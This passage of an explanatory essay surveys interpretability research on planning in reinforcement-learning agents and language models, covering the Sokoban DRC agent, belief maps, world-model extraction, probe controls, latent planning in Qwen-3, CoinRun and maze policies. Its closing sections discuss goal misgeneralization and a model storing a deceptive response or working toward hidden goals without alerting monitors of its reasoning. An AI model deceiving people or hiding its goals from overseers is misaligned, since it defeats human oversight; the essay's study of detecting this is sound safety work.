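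Larger boards give even better evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. It could still solve a level with zigzag corridors at sizes up to 15 by 15, and the level with the two dead-end walls at 20 by 20. It failed on larger versions because the values in the path channels faded as the path got longer.

The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plans by 1.2. With no further training, the network solved the zigzag level up to 25 by 25 and the other one at 40 by 40. (The main text of the paper gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The original output layer accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so a small probe chose the moves from the activations instead. The levels were specially designed, so success on them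 does not mean that the network can solve large levels in general. But making stored answers for a small board 20% stronger would not produce answers for a 40 by 40 board, so the weights must contain a method that previously did not reach far enough.

### Layers or memory

If building a plan takes many small steps, a network needs either many layers or a memory that lets it continue on the next move. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared the two in Sokoban agents similar to DRC, except that they run through their layers only once per move. The researchers kept the total computation per move roughly constant, so agents with fewer layers had more units working in parallel. For the largest amount of computation they tried, the agents solved these shares of 1,000 test levels:

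| Layers | With memory between moves | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the agents do not need memory to know where things are. Even so, a single layer with memory did better than 16 layers without it. Part of the gap between shallow networks with and without memory has a simpler explanation, because one layer can hardly relate a box to a target across the board, and memory overcomes that limit by letting information travel further with every move.

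Anokhin and colleagues then used Bush and colleagues' method to compare how plans develop in a two-layer and a four-layer network. At the start of a level, probes recovered more of the agent's future path from the four-layer network. The two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two solved almost the same number of levels. The two-layer agent seems to start moving with an unfinished plan and complete it on the way. The researchers did not edit these plans, so the comparison does not establish that the plans control the agent's moves.

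Deep networks without memory perform well, so they may build a plan within a single forward pass. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one such feed-forward network, a ResNet. If they are right, planning does not depend on recurrence. Nobody has yet described the ResNet's method in as much detail as DRC's.

### How does the network judge a plan?

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and that changing these plans changes its actions. These are two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. The third, that the network evaluates plans by predicting their consequences, is harder to establish.

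Pruning dead ends is a form of evaluation, because a collision several squares away can count against a route before the agent has taken a step. But pruning only rules out impossible routes, and an agent also has to choose between the possible ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels act somewhat like a $Q$ function. Positive values spread from the targets and negative values from the obstacles, and the network selects the stronger direction on each square.

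Real $Q$ values would also reflect the length of the route, since every move carries a penalty of 0.1. To test this, the researchers used a level where a box could take a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes in its activations, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one.

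In this level, the network chose the route that was closer to completion. It normally chooses short routes because they take fewer steps to build and so tend to connect first. This bias comes from how quickly routes are built, and the values in the channels do not record it. The test covers a single level with an artificial starting point, but it shows how an agent can behave as if it compared route lengths without representing them.

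For comparison, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes RP1, a planner with a separate evaluator. RP1 predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, uses a trained value function to estimate how far that outcome is from the goal, and revises the sequence based on the estimate. Because the evaluator is separate, researchers can replace it without changing the search. Sommer and Schilling did this with a standard planner that had to find distant goals in a two-room environment. With one world model, replacing a simple distance measure with the learned value function raised the planner's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0%. With another, the success rate fell slightly, from 52.0% to 49.3%.

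DRC has no such separate part in its planning process. It has a critic, but the critic does not choose the moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels, in which case its output would depend on the plan rather than guide it. Values shaped the network during training, but there is little evidence so far that explicit estimates of future reward direct its planning during play.

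This affects Taufeeque and colleagues' larger claim that DRC proves mesa-optimisers can exist as agents. DRC builds and discards possible routes, which fits the search that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Its channels also represent whether a route is open and leads to a target, which could count as a simple internal objective. Its preference for short routes fits the definition less well, because it is only a side effect of how paths grow.

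### What the account leaves out

The explanation is most complete for the path of a single box, but much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking each other. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan it chooses, and not always for the better.

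Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks that they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. Most of these networks also had the mutual suppression between directions. In the main network, this suppression was in place after 19 million moves, less than 1% of training.

All five networks, however, share a design that suits Sokoban unusually well. DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for every square and passes information between neighbouring squares, and each move in Sokoban changes only neighbouring squares. The network can therefore represent a path on the board almost directly as a path in its activations. A transformer, or a network without this map-like layout, might learn something quite different. Planning this way would also be harder in chess, because pieces can cross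 the whole board in one move and an opponent chooses every second move.

Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, another game on a grid. Sommer and Schilling cite the two Sokoban studies and Sommer's 2026 paper, *Planning as emergent behavior in reinforcement learning with relational hidden states*, as evidence that planning can emerge through reinforcement learning. It is still an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without the convenient spatial structure of a grid.

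## What can a policy's internals reveal if its planning was done in training?

The Sokoban agent builds its route while it plays, so researchers could find the route in its activations. A policy that stores only an action for each state contains no such route. In the three-state example, training made the policy go right at A because of a reward two moves later, but the entry for A contains only "right".

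We should expect a neural network of this kind to have features that detect whatever in the present situation affects future reward, such as a nearby hazard. Later layers should combine these features into preferences between the available actions, and into an estimate of value if the network outputs one. We should not expect the network to represent a list of future steps.

Failing to find a plan in a policy's internals is therefore no evidence that the policy is short-sighted. The tic-tac-toe player sets traps several moves long using only a table of numbers, and the chess endgame networks with stored distances force mates up to 16 moves away, but neither has to represent the later moves.

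### What a value leaves out

With a discount factor of 0.9, going right from A is worth 8.1 because the agent collects 10 two steps later. A reward of 9 one step later would also give 8.1, and so would an 81% chance of an immediate 10. The number alone does not show which of these produced it.

The information is lost in the backup, when the agent updates its value for A using the stored value of B, which is 9. The update would be the same if B gave a reward of 9 and ended the task. This compression lets a one-step choice reflect distant rewards, but the resulting value doesn't show how distant they were. A stored policy keeps even less, since "right" is the correct entry for A in every environment where going right is best.

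In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that one cannot in general recover an agent's intended outcome (the future states its values take into account) from its $Q$ values after training. Their proof uses a small undiscounted problem in which the agent first moves to an upper or a lower state, then moves up or down. Moving up twice or down twice earns 2, and any other pair of moves earns 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, so someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent will take.

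Their theorem is that no explanation after training is possible in any problem with several optimal policies. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that no method can always succeed from a single value. With the full table of $Q$ values and a model of the environment, one could follow the greedy actions forward, leaving only the tie at the start unresolved.

But a simulation shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what its values were based on. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It stopped drawing cards too early because its values overstated the risk of going over 21, an error that a simulation with the real odds would not have revealed.

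### Recording the expected future

To keep this information, Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table during training, which they call a *belief map*. Write $H_{s,a}$ for the discounted number of times the agent expects to take each action in each state, if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$. After every move to a new state $s'$, the agent updates the map alongside its $Q$ values:

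$$H_{s,a} \leftarrow H_{s,a} + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H_{s',a^*} - H_{s,a}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the update, $a^*$ is the greedy action in $s'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is 1 for the move the agent has just made and 0 for all others. This is the Q-learning update with a record of the move in place of the reward. The table it learns is a kind of successor representation. If this table and the $Q$ table both start at zero and rewards depend only on the state and action, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives exactly the agent's current $Q$ values at every point in training, even while those values are still wrong.

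In the three-state example, the finished map for going right from A contains 1 for that move, 0.9 for going right from B and 0.81 for going right from C. If going right from B instead gave a reward of 9 and ended the task, the map would contain only the 1 and the 0.9. The two maps show different futures, although both give going right from A a value of 8.1.

Yau and colleagues found this ambiguity in a simulated taxi task, where the best and second-best actions led to two equally good routes. The maps showed both routes, while the $Q$ values showed only that the actions were equally good.

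The map matches the values exactly only when both are stored in tables. A deep network starts with random weights, so its map and values differ from the start, and training makes the map only approximately right. Yau and colleagues warn that an inaccurate map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Their method also has to run during training, so it can't help with a finished policy whose developers didn't record the map.

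A belief map includes everything the agent expects, even outcomes it doesn't act to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient and the patient dies. Withholding surgery would not have been just as good for the robot had it been guaranteed to cause the patient's death, so the robot did not intend the death, even if its belief map included death as an expected result of operating.

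### A model of the world without a plan

An agent's choices can reveal more if it can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can extract an approximate model of the environment from such an agent's policy, without access to its activations. The term "world model" is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

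The agents in their proof receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must have a chance of success of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in the extracted model is then at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a probability of 0.5, the estimate obtained from an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps is off by at most 0.1. Reducing that bound to 0.01 requires perfect performance on goals of up to 5,001 steps. If the event has a probability of 0.01, the bound at 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about rare events.

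In this method, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues. For example, Kenton and colleagues' mouse slips on a quarter of its moves. Suppose it can aim for either at most $k$ slips in 50 attempts or more than $k$, and its first action shows which it chose. A capable mouse picks the more likely outcome. As the observer varies $k$, the mouse's choice switches at around 12 or 13, which gives an estimated slip rate of about 25%.

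The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the dynamics never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, claims to relax these conditions on the agent.

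Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents their guarantee did not cover. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound meaningless. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the models' errors shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy places no useful limits on the environment's transition probabilities.

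These results are compatible with those of Yau and colleagues, who ask which future an agent expects, given its values for one reward function, whereas Richens and colleagues ask how the environment works, given an agent's choices under many goals. In the three-state example, all three entries are "right", which reveals almost nothing about where the moves lead. If the agent could also follow instructions such as "visit A, then leave from C", its choices would have to vary with the layout and would therefore reveal it. But even a perfect model of the environment would not show which of two equally good routes the agent expects to take.

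Being able to extract a model of the environment from a policy does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The proof applies to any architecture, including a table with an entry for every goal and every history. An agent using this table would look up its actions without predicting anything, just as Block's conversation machine looks up its replies, but an observer could still work out the environment's dynamics from the entries.

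Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) establishes only that a controller acts deterministically, and only under strong assumptions. They reject the claim that it shows anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. A policy that takes the same action in every state would count as deterministic, as the three-state policy does by always going right.

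### Future moves that a probe can find without a plan

A probe can predict an agent's future moves even if the network contains no plan. Suppose the policy $\pi$ and the environment $f$ are both deterministic. The current state fixes the action, and the two together fix the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big)$$

Applying this repeatedly gives every later state and action. A network that represents only the current state therefore contains all the information a probe needs to predict later moves. In the three-state example, a probe that reads the agent's position could learn that A is followed by three moves to the right, B by two and C by one. It would learn these sequences from the agent's past behaviour, even though the policy stores only one move for each state.

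Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point about language models, which generate text one token at a time. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always repeats one token, or of one that counts up in twos, but neither model has to plan.

One control is to probe the raw input as well as the activations. If the future is just as easy to read from the input, the activations provide no evidence of a plan. Bush and colleagues used this control in Sokoban, and their probes did far better on the activations, so the network had made the future easier to read. On this evidence alone, the probes could still be reading a feature that predicts the route without being a plan, such as whether a box can reach a particular target.

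Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Random layers preserve much of the input, so a probe that succeeds on them must be computing most of the answer itself. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe was far less accurate on a network with random weights, which shows that training made the information available, but not that the trained network uses it.

To find out whether it does, researchers have to edit the policy's internals and compare the effects with those of random edits, because any disturbance can change behaviour, as some random edits did in Sokoban.

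Even a successful edit can mislead researchers, because editing the network's information about a future move may also change its information about the present. A policy that stored only one response per state would then act as if it were in a different state, and all its later moves might change too. Researchers should therefore check that their edit leaves the information about the current state intact.

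### A causal standard for plans

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for *latent planning*, the planning a language model does without writing it down. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce it (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to produce earlier text that leads up to that word or concept (backward planning).

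For example, a model given the text "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" later, the model meets the forward condition. It probably does not meet the backward condition, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model needs to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but the two smallest models always chose "a".

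The researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal computation into features. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written "a" or "an". Switching off such features made the models less likely to correctly choose "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the mistakes. Strengthening random features did not help.

To test whether these features made "an" more likely directly, through a learned association between two words, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate features, including some that select the article.

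The researchers found less planning in poetry. When a model completed a rhyming couplet, it typically wrote most of the second line before features for the approaching line end caused it to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one, the largest model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. However, the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. The backward condition therefore failed, although the larger models came closer to meeting it.

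In a further experiment, the researchers took features for particular rhyme words from these couplets and strengthened them while the models continued simple stories. The larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". This is limited evidence of planning a few words ahead, because the features were rare and the results depended on how much the researchers strengthened them.

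Qwen-3 14B is a small model, and both kinds of planning increased with size, so the results don't rule out more planning in larger models. Lindsey and colleagues, whom Hanna and Ameisen cite, found backward planning when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote couplets.

This standard also applies to reinforcement learning policies. A stored future move counts as part of a plan if it leads the agent both to make that move later and to take earlier actions that make it possible. The Sokoban agent's stored pushes seem to meet both conditions, since the agent relies on them later and uses them to work out where it has to walk first. A pure store would not meet them, because it has no separate representation of a later move that could influence an earlier one.

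### Features behind a value estimate

Researchers can learn a lot about a policy without assuming that it contains a plan. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an actor–critic agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids hazards to reach a coin at the right end of each level. The network sees one image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a policy and a value. Since the coin provides the only reward, the value estimates the time-discounted chance of reaching it.

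To explain a value, Hilton and colleagues increased the activations of one hidden layer from zero to their actual level and measured how much each activation contributed to the change in the value. They grouped the contributions into features, several of which corresponded to objects in the game. Coins usually raised the value, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it.

They then edited the weights so that later layers could no longer respond to a particular feature. The table shows in how many of 10,000 levels each type of hazard caused the agent to fail.

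| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The researchers found these features through the value output, but removing them changed the agent's actions, so the policy must use them too. The buzzsaw feature is only part of the explanation, because the last row shows that the agent failed much more often when it couldn't see buzzsaws at all.

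None of these features represents a list of future moves, but the study does not rule out a plan elsewhere in the network, because Hilton and colleagues were not looking for one and had trouble interpreting the other layers.

Training data also affected what the network stored. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent approached the end of a level, and the features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how much time remained and used the scenery to tell where it was. It completed more than 99.9% of its training levels but fewer than 65% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of both training and new levels. Their features were also easier to interpret, though Hilton and colleagues call these results mainly illustrative. The two researchers who scored the features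 could sometimes infer how many levels an agent had trained on, and stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

### When value and policy disagree

The critic's output need not explain what the actor does. Hilton and colleagues found that the network once mistook a background shape for a coin, and its value estimate jumped from 95% to 98%. Another time, it mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

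Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more lasting disagreement between actor and critic. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The actor kept running as far right as it could, even past the wall at the end of the level, but the critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed it.

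Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's value estimates would expect it to stop at the wall. During training, the actor and the critic had learned slightly different substitutes for the coin, which did not matter as long as the coin and both substitutes were in the same place. Researchers who want to find out what a policy prefers therefore have to study the part of the network that chooses the actions.

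### Steering a policy through its goal features

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

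Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a fork and had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. For a given number of steps, straight-line distance doesn't affect how long the agent takes to get there. The preference therefore looks more like a learned response to nearby cheese than the result of comparing routes.

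About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location.

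Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a single point in one channel, to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the top right.

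The researchers also compared the activations for the same maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference often made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more. A similar edit for the top-right corner had an effect when they added it but not when they subtracted it, so neither edit could both strengthen and weaken the agent's pursuit of a goal.

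The experiments show that the network represents a target location and that this representation helps determine its actions, but not how the network uses the location to choose a direction at each fork. It might store responses to common maze shapes, trace a path internally, or do some of both.

### Where to look for the objective

Some proposals for making AI systems safe depend on finding a search process inside the network. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that, with good enough interpretability tools, people could align a system by changing what its internal search aims for. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes how researchers would identify the network's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, then find a search process that can accept different targets, and point it at that concept. One difficulty, according to the post, is that such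 concepts may be very fuzzy.

A policy that only stores the results of earlier planning has no search to redirect. A policy that does search may still be hard to redirect if the search relies on stored values. AlphaZero's search scores positions by the expected result of the game. If the goal were instead to save as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those values would be of little use. The Sokoban agent may be easier to redirect, because it builds paths backwards from the squares it represents as targets.

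The maze results suggest a less ambitious approach. Mini and colleagues partly redirected a policy by editing a location that influenced its choices, without finding a search. But the edits were least effective in places the agent did not normally go, so this kind of control may be weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want to rely on it.

Without an explicit search, researchers have to infer an agent's objective from its learned preferences, its training data and its reward. The reward alone is not enough, since the CoinRun agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin but learned to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied levels. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. The reward was the same, but reaching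 the end of a level no longer guaranteed reaching the coin.

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that aligning an amortised agent is a different problem from aligning a direct optimiser. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave arbitrarily differently from before, so he thinks its safety depends on its reward function. An amortised agent repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past, so the design of its training data matters too. Millidge expects such an agent to behave in new situations much as it did before, and thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely.

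Staying close to trained behaviour is not always safe. The CoinRun agent did what it had done in training and ran past the coin. Millidge accepts that an amortised agent can generalise wrongly and calls this the main risk if the training data contains little unsafe behaviour.

A stored habit can also be harmful without any plan for a monitor to detect. Hanna and Ameisen want to track latent planning partly because it could let a model work towards hidden goals without alerting people who read its written reasoning. Their method could reveal a plan the model makes as it writes. But if training had rewarded a deceptive response in certain situations, a model could store that response and later produce it without planning, just as the tic-tac-toe player produces its traps. To find such habits, developers would need to examine the training data and test the model in many situations.

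Millidge's argument also assumes that training stores a set of responses. He acknowledges that a network might instead learn to perform direct optimisation internally, in which case people would overestimate its safety and underestimate how well it generalises. He thought this would be difficult without recurrence, although a language model could get around the limit by feeding its own output back in as input. The Sokoban agent is recurrent, and after researchers strengthened some of its weights, its stored procedure could plan routes on boards far larger than those it trained on, which stored moves could not have done.
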